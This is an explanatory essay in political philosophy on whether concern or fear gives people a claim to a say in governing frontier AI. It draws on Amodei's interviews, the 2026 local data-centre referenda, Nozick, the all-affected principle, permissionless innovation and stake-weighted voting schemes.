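# Does Concern or Fear Give People a Claim to Influence How a Transformative Technology Is Governed?

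## Concern, influence and authority

Technologies that may change a great deal at once, such as nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI), tend to frighten people, and frightened people often demand a say in how those technologies are governed. A say is any recognised influence on a decision, from a chance to speak at a public meeting to the power to block a project. Political and moral philosophers disagree about whether fear itself supports the demand. The claim may have to rest instead on how the decision affects a person's life, the danger it puts them in, what they know, or their standing as an equal citizen. AI has made the question more pressing because a handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, and some of the people who run those companies are also worried.

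Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In November 2025 he told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he wanted regulation. *Anthropic knows AI comes with risks*, the CBS News video page, describes him as warning about unregulated AI "while also racing against competitors" to develop it. After Amodei spoke of his discomfort, Cooper asked, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?", referring to the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one", as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

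Nobody elected Amodei, but that settles less than it seems to, since nobody elects the head of a car company either. AI companies, however, were largely policing themselves, because Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Amodei had also told the programme that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Someone who believes that and keeps building AI can expect people to ask what gives them the right. But nobody elected the alarmed viewer either. If the right to decide comes from election, alarm gives it to neither Amodei nor the viewer.

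People were still arguing over the exchange a year later. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, presented Amodei as explaining why voters should not decide AI's future. That reading is hard to reconcile with his request to Cooper for more regulation.

### What "I am worried" can mean

A person who says "I am worried about AI" may be reporting a feeling, such as dread or unease, which is concern in the strict sense. They may also be stating a belief that some harm is likely enough and bad enough to matter. Or they may be referring to an interest, something in their life that will go worse if the technology goes ahead or, for some people, if it does not.

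Fear, belief in a danger and having an interest at stake usually occur together, but in unusual cases they occur separately. A nervous flyer can accept every statistic about air safety and still be afraid. An actuary can put the chance of a disaster at one in ten and feel nothing in particular. A household may face a higher electricity bill because of a data centre that nobody in the house has heard of, so it has an interest at stake without any related feeling or belief. If a pill removed the feeling and changed nothing else, the flyer would have nothing left to complain about, but the household's bill would still go up.

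Evidence can refute a belief. It can also show that a feeling is out of proportion, though the feeling may persist. A person's interests do not depend on what that person thinks of them. A letter of worry may express any of the three, so an agency that receives ten thousand of them does not yet know whether to reassure the writers, check its figures or change the plan.

Arguments about the motives of AI executives often blur these differences. When Anthropic announced that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules bent to suit the firms they govern, were scaring everyone with dubious studies. His reply both disputes a belief and alleges a self-interested motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial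 ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Sincere concern doesn't establish that the belief behind it is true, or that the person who holds it should be in charge.

### From a hearing to a veto

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". "A say" is as vague as "worried", since it could mean anything from submitting suggestions to voting in a referendum.

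The weakest form of influence is a hearing, in which the decision-maker listens and then does as it likes. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, once asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest changes to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Lovely (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that the company alone chooses whether and how to use such suggestions, and that this makes the exercise little more than market research.

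At the next level, the decision-maker owes people an explanation. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) proposes a version of this for schools and public agencies. Before signing an AI contract, the agency would publish a plain-language account of what data the system needs, who may use the data and who can suspend the system. It would give the people affected time to question the terms, and afterwards tell them which concerns had changed the final agreement. That last step matters most, because an agency that had ignored everybody's concerns would have to say so in writing.

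People can be given reasons for a decision and still have no power over it. In The Oprah Podcast's *The Co-Founders of Claude AI Tell Oprah About the Impact* (2026), Oprah Winfrey asked Amodei a question that Claude had drafted for her: how did he justify the risk of human extinction to "the rest of us who didn't get a vote"? He answered that many companies were building AI, and that nobody could stop the train but one could steer it clear of the rocks. However, he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic itself would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Winfrey's audience could dispute his answer but had no say in the decision.

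A duty to weigh a person's interests is stronger still, because it makes a decision that leaves them out a bad decision. The person need not speak, or even exist yet. Parents weigh the interests of infants, and a planning board can weigh those of people who will live in the town in thirty years. The weakness is that the decision-maker does the weighing, and outsiders find it hard to tell whether those interests were considered at all.

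A binding vote gives people a share in the decision itself. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Americans in ten states voted on nearly 40 local measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Miller (2026) reports in *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* that the industry won only one of them, in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the results banned or halted construction. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters said that the city council should not approve data centres for AI. But the referendum was advisory, so it let voters make their opposition clear and left the decision with the council.

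A veto is the strongest form of influence, because it lets one person or group stop something regardless of what everyone else wants. But a town that can veto a data centre can't use that power to make the company build it somewhere better or to make electricity cheaper.

The order ranks each kind of say by how far it lets people change an outcome against the wishes of the other decision-makers. It is rough, because in practice one vote among a hundred million may have less effect than a private meeting with a minister. It also doesn't account for what people get a say about. A hearing on whether to build a data centre may matter more than a binding vote on the colour of its fence. Lovely's deeper complaint is that AI companies ask the public how it would adjust the technology but never whether to build it. Daly makes a similar point about ordinary life online, where people choose freely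 among the options on a screen but have very little influence over who puts them there.

### Influence, authority and legitimacy

A hearing, a set of reasons and a duty to weigh people's interests are forms of influence, because they affect a decision only through whoever makes it. Authority is the right to make a decision that others must accept. A binding vote gives people a share of that authority, and a veto gives them the right to block a decision. The difference between influence and authority is hard to see when everyone agrees, because a company will follow advice it already agrees with.

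The difference between influence and authority matters in Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving employee-level access to evaluators from groups such as METR, which tests AI systems. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. He cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will end up applying for jobs there. That is a guess, and better pay might prove it wrong, but Anthropic could still revoke the evaluators' authority however much they earned.

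By November Amodei had moved some way towards the critics. His second essay lists embedded evaluators among five elements of proposed legislation. If a legislature passed it, evaluators admitted at a company's invitation would become more like inspectors. He still describes democratic governments and industry as working together to govern the pace of AI, and he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". The phrase "working together" leaves open who prevails when the two disagree. In a CBS interview that September, which Lovely quotes, a reporter asked whether he would give the technology up to the government. Amodei said he feared that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, though he was unsure about "handing over". His fear is reasonable, but it supports dividing authority among governments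 more strongly than it supports leaving authority with companies in the meantime.

Authority also differs from power. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Angelo (2026) reports Amodei's remark that power in the AI industry had become concentrated in a few people "almost overnight, almost by accident". People who gain power by accident still have it, but whether they have any right to it is a question of legitimacy, the quality that makes it rightful for a person or body to hold and use decision-making power. (Social scientists often use the word for whether people accept the arrangement, which is easier to measure, but a public may accept a fraud or reject a fair result.) Cooper was asking about legitimacy in the first sense. Election is its most familiar source, but some people defend ownership, law, consent or competence as others. Lovely thinks that Amodei in effect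 relies on competence, and claims a primary say "by virtue of being the best at building the technology". Amodei himself says that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI.

### Four worried people

A resident who lives beside a field where a company plans a data centre has local worries. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control among the concerns behind the November votes. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. The resident can check much of what she believes against a utility's prices or a noise survey. Her interest in the outcome gives her a claim to influence the decision, whether or not she worries about it. Being a citizen of a town that has authority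 over its own land gives her a second ground for that claim.

A worker in the sort of junior office job that Amodei expects AI to take over may have more to lose than the resident, but the basis for giving him a say is harder to identify. Firms often put their competitors' employees out of work, and few people conclude that each employee should have had a veto. The worker also has no obvious council to petition, because the decision is split among his employer, its customers and an AI company.

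The safety researcher expects a catastrophe. Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safety staff in February 2026 with the words "The world is in peril", expressed similar alarm, though not necessarily the same forecast. If the researcher is right, she loses what everybody else loses, so her interest gives her no better claim than her neighbour has. Only her belief and the evidence she can offer for it set her apart. If the evidence turns out to be bad, she loses her special claim, however frightened she remains. The resident who has misjudged the noise from the building still has a claim, because it rests on living next door.

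A contented user may rely on a chatbot every day, hope for the new medicines that AI companies talk about, and fear that regulators will take all this away. Restrictions do burden people like him. Anthropic, for example, suspends accounts that seem to belong to under-18s, and its founders conceded to Winfrey that it suspends some adults' accounts by mistake. His worry is the opposite of the researcher's, but any rule that gave people influence because they were worried would have to give him influence too.

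Even if all four were equally worried, their claims would differ. The resident has a strong claim to a say over one field, but no special claim to a say over how a company trains its models elsewhere. The researcher has a good claim to be heard by whoever decides, but that is not the same as a claim to decide. The worker and the user can each insist that someone weigh what they stand to lose, though the decision may well go against one of them. All of these arguments would still hold if the four took the pill that removes their worry.

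Some people conclude that concern alone gives nobody authority. Others would give a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects (the all-affected principle). Some would leave more of the decision to those who know more, while others would give it to citizens as equals, whatever they know or feel. These groups disagree about whether fear is itself a harm, whether it is evidence of danger, and whether anyone may put others at risk without their consent. Governments have tried giving worried publics a say, and the results are relevant to all of these positions.

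## The case that concern alone gives no authority

People who deny that fear gives anyone authority can argue that even when a decision changes the whole course of a person's life, that person may not have a right to take part in making it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) gave the best-known argument for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He was defending a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. One view he had to answer was that people are entitled to a say in any decision that seriously affects their lives. Securing that right for everyone might require a much larger government than the one he wanted.

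### Suitors, musicians and a moose

Nozick argues that people can be deeply affected by a decision without having a right to a say in it. In his example, four men propose to a woman. Her choice will shape her life and theirs, and perhaps the lives of other people who hoped to marry one of the men, but nobody would have the five of them vote on whom she should marry. The decision is hers, and the men she turns down lose nothing they had a right to, however upset they are.

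In Nozick's next example, Arturo Toscanini conducts an orchestra that makes good money only while he leads it. If he retires, the musicians will have to look for other jobs, and most will probably find worse ones, but that gives them no right to a say in his retirement. Thidwick, a moose in a Dr. Seuss story, need not obey the animals living in his antlers when they vote against crossing the lake to where there is more food. In another example, people borrow a bus for a year, arrange their lives around it and keep it in good repair. When the owner comes home on the agreed date, their dependence on the bus gives them no say in what happens to it. Nozick thinks the same of a printing press that its borrowers have used to earn a better living.

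These cases are counterexamples to the rule that a deep effect on someone's life always gives that person a right to share in the decision. The suitors are deeply affected but have no such right. It doesn't follow that deep effects never give anyone a say. Nozick himself treats killing a person or chopping off their arm differently, as acts that violate the victim's rights and that nobody may do.

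Nozick also doubts that anything significant remains for affected people to have a say in once we exclude those violations and every decision that somebody else has a right to make. This bolder conclusion depends on his account of who has which rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists the underpinning of those rights, "if any", among the main topics for discussion. The narrower conclusion doesn't need his account, since a socialist can also think that a woman should choose her own husband.

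Now add a fifth man, who has never met the woman and will lose nothing by her marriage, but who has somehow come to dread it. If the four men who hoped to share her life have no vote, he can hardly have one. He might reply that the dread makes him miserable, and that misery is an effect. But the suitors are miserable too, and it gets them nothing. Fear may point to some effect on a person's life or it may be such an effect, and in neither case does it give more of a right to decide than the effect does. (Elsewhere in the book Nozick considers whether people who frighten others owe them compensation, which is a separate matter from who decides.)

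The suitors may still have a claim to something less than a vote. Nozick adds in brackets that a person with the right to decide may still have to take the effects on others into account. This is consistent with his theory, which, as *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* explains, covers only enforceable duties to individuals, a small part of morality. A conductor who quits by telegram an hour before the concert has treated his musicians badly, even if he has violated none of their rights, because they could fairly expect some notice, though not a vote on his decision.

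### A vote weighted by fear

Suppose a town of a hundred voters decides to count fear when it votes. Each resident rates how much they fear the result they oppose, from 1 to 10, and their vote counts that many times. Ninety residents favour a project and would be mildly sorry to lose it, so each reports a 1. The other ten oppose it and are terrified, so each reports a 10. The ten win by 100 to 90. Because the majority is nine times as large, the minority wins whenever its average score is more than nine times the majority's.

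The supporters will report higher numbers at the next vote. If only two of the ninety report a 10 instead of a 1, the project wins by 108 to 100. The opponents can't respond, because they are already at the top of the scale. Soon everyone has reason to report a 10, and the count becomes 900 to 100, the same nine-to-one result as an ordinary vote. By then the rule makes a difference only to people who still answer honestly, because a calm resident who truthfully reports a 1 has a tenth of her neighbour's power.

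Few of these people need to lie. If fear brings influence, people can gain influence by frightening themselves, and even more by frightening others. The builder can run advertisements about the jobs the town will lose, and the opponents can run their own about poisoned children. The town could discourage exaggeration by giving everyone a fixed number of points to divide among many decisions, so that giving this project a 10 leaves fewer points for the next. But then the points would measure how much each resident wants to win, and a person can want very much to win without being afraid.

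The rule would be unfair even if everyone scored their concern honestly. Two sisters share a house beside the site, with the same view and the same electricity bill. One lies awake over the project while the other shrugs, and for that reason alone, the first has ten times as much power. A neighbour who has not heard of the project has no fear to report, even though building may be about to start behind her garden. Nervous people can vote according to their fears in ordinary elections too, but each of them still has only one vote, which matters a good deal to anyone who thinks that citizens should share power as equals.

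It can still seem right that the ten should win, because we assume that the most frightened people have the most to lose. If the project would dry up their wells and save the other ninety a few minutes' driving, the ten have a strong argument, but it rests on the harm to their wells rather than on their fear. If the scores stayed the same but the ten lived across town and got their fear from a film, while the ninety were calm about losing their only clinic if the project failed, the ten would still win by 100 to 90. Hardly anyone would then think that they should.

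Weighting votes by what people actually stand to lose is a better idea, though philosophers dispute that too. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby reject two recent proposals for weighting votes.

The supporters' scores also measure fear, but of losing the project. Some people, like the contented chatbot user, are afraid of losing AI or of getting it too slowly. The venture capital firm a16z published an essay that calls developing AI a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear", and expresses hope for new medicines and ways to solve climate change. The firm has money at stake because it invests in technology companies, but a patient with an incurable disease could say much the same without any financial interest. A fear of AI and an equal fear of delay would cancel out. If one is stronger, the town learns who is more upset but still doesn't know whether the project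 is dangerous.

### Disapproval that presents itself as fear

People sometimes fear how others choose to live. In *The democratic boundary problem reconsidered*, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls preferences about other people's private lives "nosy preferences". He thinks that even if your neighbour's reading or sex life disgusts you so much that your own well-being is seriously at stake, you should have no power over either. His view carries some weight here because, unlike Nozick, he defends the principle that people should have influence over decisions that affect them. He just doesn't count every disturbance as the right kind of effect.

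In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley makes a related complaint about campaigns against AI. He distinguishes two ideas of democracy. Pluralist democracy lets people with very different beliefs about the good life control how they are governed, but stops any group from forcing its vision on the rest. Homogenizing democracy takes it on faith that a good majority already shares the true values, and makes everyone live by them.

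Masley's example is a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything anyone builds. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. Most of their neighbours believe the mosque would teach a false religion that sends people to hell, so they will probably vote against it. The Catholic voters may be entirely sincere, and by their own beliefs they are trying to prevent the worst thing that can happen to anyone. If sincere fear of a terrible harm gave people authority, these voters would have the authority to block the mosque.

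He sees the homogenizing idea in the slogan that "no one is asking for" data centres. He points out that about a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and that half of the web developers in one poll say they use AI of some kind daily. If a quarter of people liked a product, half hated it and the rest didn't care, he thinks it would be obviously wrong to ban it on those numbers. He also suspects that people who just dislike AI often use talk of harm to neighbours as a "cudgel". He has looked into the stories about dry taps and evacuated towns and found most of them unfounded, and as far as he can tell, data centres burden their neighbours no more than other industry does.

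That last claim may well be true of most data centres but false of a particular one. Testing the well or checking the utility's prices would show which. If the well has run dry, the complaint is valid even if the person making it already hated AI. The mosque is also an easier case, because most democracies protect worship from majorities and none protects data centres in the same way. Towns routinely restrict where companies may build factories. Masley's example is a reason not to give towns complete control over everything, but a town doesn't need that much control to limit noise and water use. The example therefore doesn't show that the towns that voted on data centres in 2026 were wrong to do so, unless their voters had no grounds beyond disapproval.

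The economist Robin Hanson suspects that a subtler kind of disapproval lies behind much of the fear of AI. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observes that many people want to pause AI until its makers can guarantee that it will always do what we would have wanted. He argues that the future was never going to share our values, even without AI. If he is right, some people who say they fear AI are really objecting to how their descendants will live, which looks like a nosy preference on a very large scale. This can't be true of everyone, because someone who thinks AI may kill her isn't judging anyone's way of life.

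Masley shares some of the larger fears. He thinks AI could make powerful people less dependent on everyone else's work, and so give them less reason to care what voters want. It could also concentrate wealth and power in the AI companies, spread dangerous new weapons, or override what humans want. He compares the spread of such weapons to your neighbours owning nuclear bombs, and thinks ordinary people should have democratic control over whether that is allowed. For dangers like these, he accepts public interventions he would not normally consider. He has "zero interest" in the Taliban's opinion of how chatbots should behave, but would reconsider if AI came to run all of society.

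These exceptions rest on danger and power over other people, so fear alone still gives no claim. But they are very broad. Anyone who shares Amodei's view of what AI may soon do will think much of frontier development is more like the neighbour's bomb than the mosque. Masley's argument would then protect a person's use of a chatbot from a disapproving majority but allow public control over training the next model. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the same data centre can switch between running a chatbot and training its successor within a day.

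### Innovation without permission

Adam Thierer, a researcher at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, has spent years defending what he calls permissionless innovation, the freedom to create new things without getting approval first. "Permissionless innovation is just about freedom," he says in R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*. He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must wait for approval, and calls that the "mother, may I" approach. In Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compares the two to a green light and a red light. He accepts that many hybrids lie between them, but he cares most about which one the law uses as its default.

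Under a green-light approach, people who want to restrict a technology have to justify the restriction. Thierer, Castillo and Russell recommend this approach for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, along with prudence and patience. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* describes Thierer's position as allowing experiments unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat", and using targeted laws to deal with particular abuses. On this view, a worried person can refuse to buy the product, sue a company that has harmed her, or present evidence of a threat, but she cannot hold up an inventor's work just because she is worried.

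The best reason to give concern alone no authority is that people can always imagine a disaster that nobody can prove won't happen. If fear of the worst case were enough to stop a technology, it would stop nearly all of them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, quotes Thierer's objection to policy "guided at every turn by fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios", and itself argues that the instinct to legislate is usually stronger than the justification for it. The benefits lost to caution are also hard to see, because patients don't campaign for medicines that haven't been invented. The Daily Economy's *Regulating AI Violates the Bourgeois Bargain* treats permissionless innovation as the most important regulatory institution for emerging technology, and predicts that regulating AI will make people poorer. The R Street Institute warns of an "innovation cage" for entrepreneurs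 and investors.

Precaution also has practical problems. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, point out that strict rules may drive AI development to countries with less oversight. The precautionary principle also gives governments little idea of what to regulate, because it starts from uncertainty about the risks it is meant to address. But they see the appeal of precaution for AI, since some of the harm might be difficult or impossible to reverse. Learning by trial and error works only if people can correct the error. If a harm arrives without much warning, the threat may not become concrete until it is too late to act, and Thierer's exception would not help. He could fix this by adding an exception for good evidence of irreversible harm. That would give more influence to people with evidence, but fear alone would still give people none.

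Defenders of the companies can add that the public has in effect already agreed. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from under 400 million in January 2025 to nearly 800 million later that year, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in September 2026. Users can leave a chatbot at any time, without waiting years for an election. On this view, a company answers to its customers, so nobody needs to elect the person who runs it. In his headline, Bolt calls it "OK" that no one elected Amodei.

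Lovely believes the opposite about the larger project, which he describes as building machines to replace people: "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He cites no poll to support his claim about how people would vote. But he and the defenders of adoption may both be right, because people can like the chatbot they have without wanting the machine its maker plans to build next. Masley reports that Americans think AI helps more than it hurts with most of the things they use it for, but also that it is more likely to make society worse. These opinions are compatible, since a student may use a chatbot because everyone else in the class does and still wish that nobody did. Her use shows that she is better off with it once the others have it, but not that she agrees to everyone having it.

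Some use of AI is barely voluntary. Bekele (2025), in *Not everyone wants to use AI*, describes Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who opposed AI because of its effect on the environment. Her job involved writing around 15 posts a day, and she says she was encouraged to use ChatGPT for them. Her employer never strictly required it, but with that workload she found it hard to avoid. Other people encounter AI because a company has added it to a product they already used. And even a user who chooses freely agrees only for himself and can't accept a risk on his neighbour's behalf. The figures do establish that a very large number of people want these products, so a decision that ignored those people would be a bad one.

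### What is left for the developers

Nozick's examples don't show that companies have authority over AI, even if fear gives the public none. In each example, the thing in question plainly belongs to whoever decides: her hand in marriage, his labour, the moose's antlers, your bus. Each decider also withholds a benefit or takes one back, whereas a company that releases a dangerous system exposes people to a harm they did not face before. Anyone who says that decision belongs to the company has to show that it had a right to impose the risk, and Nozick's examples don't establish such a right.

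Even the woman's decision was not entirely private, because democratic laws had limited her options before any of the men proposed. *Membership within and beyond Borders*, the chapter on immigration in Fung and Gray (2024), agrees that the suitors should have no vote, but notes that when Nozick's book appeared she could not legally have married another woman. The example shows that a right to choose among the available options doesn't include a right to decide what the options are. It doesn't show that majorities choose good limits, since many people now think those laws were unjust. Similarly, a company may be free to choose which model to sell but have no authority over which models the law should allow.

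An AI executive's fear of the technology gives them no more authority over it than anyone else's fear does. In *Fear of democracy as fear of technology*, Malik (2024) warns about people who call a technology too dangerous for anyone but a chosen few to control, and who want it placed "beyond democratic pressure". Malik does not think AI is about to extinguish humanity, but his warning would apply equally if it were.

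Concern can still be a good reason to pay attention. If everyone on a street is afraid because they smell gas, the gas company should check the pipes, but their fear doesn't give them a right to run the company. Like the resident beside the data centre, they may also have claims that don't depend on being afraid.

The view that fear gives people no authority may still allow the public considerable influence over AI companies. In *The Principle of Affected Interests*, Fung (2013) discusses the woman who can turn down four suitors without asking anyone. He thinks her case refutes the view that affected people should have a say only when that view is carelessly stated, so that it covers individuals' intimate choices. He would apply it to organisations, including private corporations, whose decisions regularly or deeply affect a person's important interests. A company whose products reach a billion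 people therefore can't claim the same exemption as the woman.

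## The case that affected people deserve a say

Fung extends a very old idea when he applies the principle of affected interests to companies. A maxim of Roman law held that what touches all must be approved by all. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the maxim to the Justinian Code, a sixth-century collection of laws, where it was a rule of private law about guardians who shared charge of a ward. Medieval lawyers applied it much more widely, and in recent decades political theorists have turned it into the all-affected principle.

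The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the best-known modern version of this argument in 1970. He wrote that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray quote his opinion that this is probably the best "general principle of inclusion that you are likely to find", and they also quote the doubts he raised soon after. A city's decisions about schools and zoning affect different residents, so the list of voters might have to change with every question. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A friend in Latin America had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Fung and Gray think some awkward implications like these may turn out to be strengths, since pollution and trade affect people in other countries who mostly can't vote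 on them.

### Who votes on who votes?

Suppose a company wants to build a data centre in a town of 6,000 voters that would draw water from a river shared with a neighbouring town of 4,000 voters. In the first town, 3,600 people are in favour and 2,400 are against. In the second, 400 are in favour and 3,600 are against. The project wins if only the first town votes, but loses by 6,000 to 4,000 if both do.

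The two towns could hold a vote on whether the neighbours should take part, but they would first have to settle whether the neighbours could vote on that. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan, who wrote an influential paper on it in 1983, concluded that it reveals a limit to what democracy can decide. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that Whelan overlooks the difference between democracy as a decision method and democracy as an ideal. Even if a vote can't settle who should be allowed to vote, a democratic ideal may still provide an answer. If the ideal is that people should share control over what affects them, the neighbours have a claim to take part even if everyone in the first town wants to keep them out.

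People value that control because it is part of running their own lives. I can choose what to read by myself, but whether the river is clean and what jobs exist depend on collective decisions. If I have no share in those decisions, other people decide much of how my life goes. Angell and Huseby describe the ideal as being the author of your own life and the co-author of the collective decisions that shape it. A kind ruler who gave everyone good jobs and clean water would not satisfy this ideal, because he could change his mind and his subjects could not stop him.

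Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, uses this rationale to limit the principle to interests in self-development, meaning the chance to build up one's abilities, and in self-determination, meaning the chance to govern one's life alone and with others. Housing, education and security matter a great deal to both, but getting a seat at a new film doesn't. This limit also denies Nozick's suitors a say, because a vote on whom the woman marries would take away the control that the principle exists to protect.

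### Actually, probably or possibly affected

The narrowest version gives a say only to people whom a decision actually affects, which can entitle people to take part only in votes they are going to lose. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a translation system that would put a group of translators out of work. If it releases the system, the decision affects the translators, so they should have had a say. But if they have a say and use it to stop the release, nothing in their lives changes, so they had no right to a say after all.

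Who is affected by a decision often depends on what gets decided, so nobody can list the participants beforehand. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, credits the philosopher Robert Goodin with noticing this problem.

One way around this problem is to include everyone the decision will probably affect. Lagerspetz, a critic of the principle, thinks its supporters want a version like this, in which competent adults have an equal right to take part if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. The translators could then claim a say in advance. However, somebody has to estimate the probabilities and choose a cut-off. A translator would get a say if the forecaster put her chance of losing her job at 60%, but might not if the forecaster put it at 5%. That chance depends partly on how likely the company is to release the system, which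 in turn depends on who has a say.

Goodin prefers to include everyone whom the decision could possibly affect, under any of the options. A company that spends $100 million on training a model could have spent it on malaria drugs, so people at risk of malaria have an interest in the decision too. Any dollar or hour could likewise have been used in a way that affected other people. Goodin therefore accepts that, ideally, almost every person on earth would have a vote on almost every decision that anyone makes. He admits that this isn't feasible and wants arrangements that come as close to it as possible.

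Lagerspetz doubts that anyone can say what "close" means here. If the whole world can't vote on something, it doesn't follow that a whole country should, because the objections to a global vote may also apply to a national one. Theorists also adopted the principle to work out where the boundaries should go, but Goodin's version has none. Warren responds by dropping the assumptions that every effect counts and that every claim is a claim to a vote. People can also influence decisions through courts, advocacy groups, protest and the freedom to leave. Someone with a small interest in a decision may be entitled only to a chance to object.

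For most decisions, Goodin's version looks absurd beside the others, because it implies that the whole world should vote on a village car park. For frontier AI, though, even the "probably affected" version includes an enormous number of people. If Amodei is right about entry-level office jobs, they include young workers in nearly every country. A critic who finds a global say ridiculous has to argue that such forecasts are wrong, or that effects of this kind don't give anyone a claim.

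### A say in proportion to the stakes

Even if a billion people have some claim to a say, their claims need not be equal. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They define a person's stake as the difference the decision makes to that person's interests, which they understand as human flourishing rather than money. On this view, equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is plausible for a national election. They add that every election so far has used unequal weights, since some people had a vote and the rest of humanity had none.

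Angell and Huseby use a simple example to argue for giving more voting weight to people with more at stake. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal would make an immense difference to a different one of them, who wants it, and a very small difference to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, so each person loses the vote that matters most to them. If the person with the most at stake has more than half the weight in each vote, all three proposals pass.

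Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove more generally that if everyone votes for their own interests and votes are weighted by stakes, the majority always picks the option that does more good, by a measure that can give extra importance to gains for the worst-off. Let *I*(*x*) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be the function that gives any such extra importance. When the choice is between *x* and *y*, the weight of each person's vote is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)) for that person. Option *x* then wins exactly when the sum of *f*(*I*(*x*)) over all the voters is greater than the sum of *f*(*I*(*y*)). Weighted majorities also can't go round in circles, as ordinary majorities sometimes do when they prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

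Suppose an AI company's new release will cost 1,000 workers $20,000 each, and a million users will gain $30 each. Under equal voting, the users win by 1,000 to 1. If votes are proportional to the dollars each person has at stake, the workers have $20 million at stake and the users have $30 million, so the users still win, but only by 3 to 2. If each worker loses $40,000 instead, the workers have $40 million at stake and they defeat the release.

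The result therefore depends on whether a worker loses $20,000 or $40,000. For someone who earned $40,000 a year, those losses equal six months and a full year without work. Gains and losses balance at nine months. Economists could easily disagree by more than six months about how long workers would be unemployed in a job market that doesn't exist yet. A mistake about the users' gains matters just as much. If users gain $19 each instead of $30, the workers' losses outweigh those gains even at $20,000 per worker.

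Dollars are also a poor measure of flourishing, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey would readily agree. If we instead measure interests by the logarithm of a person's annual income, losing half of it counts equally whether someone is rich or poor. Each worker again loses $20,000. If everyone starts with $40,000, the users' lead shrinks to about 750 to 693. If everyone starts with $30,000 and the gains and losses in dollars stay the same, the workers lead by about 1,099 to 1,000.

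One objection is that anyone who can measure stakes this precisely doesn't need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we may know how much is at stake for people without knowing which way they will vote, which is often true. A planning office can see that a new road matters more to people on one street than to the rest of the town without knowing whether they want it. But in the example we knew from the start that the workers would lose and the users would gain, so whoever supplied the figures made the decision, and the vote only added them up.

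The company has the best data on its users, but it also has a strong incentive to find that they gain a lot. A union has the opposite incentive. A public statistics office might be fairer than either, but people would have to agree on who appoints it, which raises much the same problem as the original disagreement about who should decide.

Under a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, no official would have to measure how much each person is affected. Everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. If each person had 100 points, a worker might put them all on the release, and a user might use a tenth of a point to save $30. With 1,000 workers and a million users, that comes to 100,000 points on each side. Angell and Huseby reject the scheme because it equalises voting power instead of giving people control over their lives. Someone whose life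 depends on five decisions has to spread the same points more thinly than someone whose life depends on one.

They also object to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of measuring stakes, which gives priority to the badly off. They complain that a poor person barely affected by a decision could outweigh a comfortable person whose whole future depends on it. That would happen only if the priority for the poor were extreme, because the formula still starts from the difference the decision makes. Their better objection is that people disagree about what justice requires, so weights that assume one theory of justice bias the vote against people who reject it.

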